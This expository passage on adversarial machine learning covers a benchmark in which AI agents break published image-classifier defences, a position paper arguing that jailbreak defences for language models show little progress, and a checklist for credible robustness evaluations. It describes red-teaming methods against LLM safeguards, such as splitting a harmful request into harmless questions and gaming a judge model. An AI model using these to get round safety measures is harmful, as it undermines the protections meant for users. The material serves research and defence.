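Because the tools for breaking defences are well known, AI agents can do some of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of a defence and asked them to defeat it. The benchmark has 24 textbook defences, rewritten to be easy to study, and 51 implementations from real research code. An agent must return altered versions of 1,000 pictures within the budget, and the attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

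The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the textbook defences and 37% of those in research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. The gap between the two models was therefore only 4 percentage points on the textbook defences, compared with 17 on research code. These scores date from 2025, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public record of individual attacks, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved so much since then that agents can probably now break far more than 37% of the defences in research code.

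The unbroken defences are not necessarily robust. In an earlier round of tests by Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, and broke 11. Most of its failures therefore came before it had a gradient to use in an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacked. Breaking a defence on the benchmark also doesn't prove that the published version is broken, since some of the implementations may be simplified. But the attempts cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so researchers could easily run an agent against their own defences before publishing them.

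### The dispute over progress

In October 2025, adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 language-model defences examined. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from image classifiers to language models has made progress less likely, for three reasons.

The problem is less well defined for chatbots than for image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label while keeping changes to the image within a fixed limit. Success against a chatbot usually means getting a harmful answer, which has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything or even retrain the model. Some attacks reveal nothing new, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker already has.

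It is also harder to solve. Gradients are a poor guide for choosing words, and in early 2025 people still found better attacks than programs did, though automated search has improved since. Without a limit on the attacker, a defender has no defined set of inputs to prove anything about.

Finally, results are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, even though it would let through every harmful answer the judge missed. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

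The paper's 2026 version has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but the argument in its abstract is almost the same.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies. One is that researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one, which was bound to look harder. Another is that a chatbot has an easier task than a classifier, because it only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while a classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. A third reply is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but warn that secrecy about how the systems work prevents outsiders from testing them.

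The strongest evidence for progress is that newer models are harder to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Some developers have evidently made attacks much more expensive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been no progress. Rando and colleagues' narrower point still holds, because a higher cost does not show that the worst-case attack has been eliminated. They recommend that researchers focus on small, precisely defined problems, as research on image classifiers did. The slow but steady gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggest that progress is possible where researchers can measure it.

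### What a credible test includes

A test without a proof can only make a claim of robustness more credible. The re-examinations suggest that it should include:

- a precise claim that states the data, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, with code and trained weights that others can attack;
- an adaptive attack on the complete defence, designed after the defence is final, with a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success;
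- attacks with and without gradients, run with more steps and restarts until the result stops changing, and averaged over any randomness;
- checks for masking, including an unlimited budget and a version of the network with planted adversarial examples;
- results on data harder than MNIST, where several detectors worked much better than on CIFAR-10;
- for a detector, the share of ordinary pictures that it wrongly rejects;
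- for a defence combined with adversarial training, a comparison with adversarial training alone;
- a separate program that loads the saved adversarial examples and checks both their size and the defence's answers, which would have caught the bug in the first attack on the ensemble;
- for a defence that withstands most attacks, a check that people still see the original class in the pictures that fool it.
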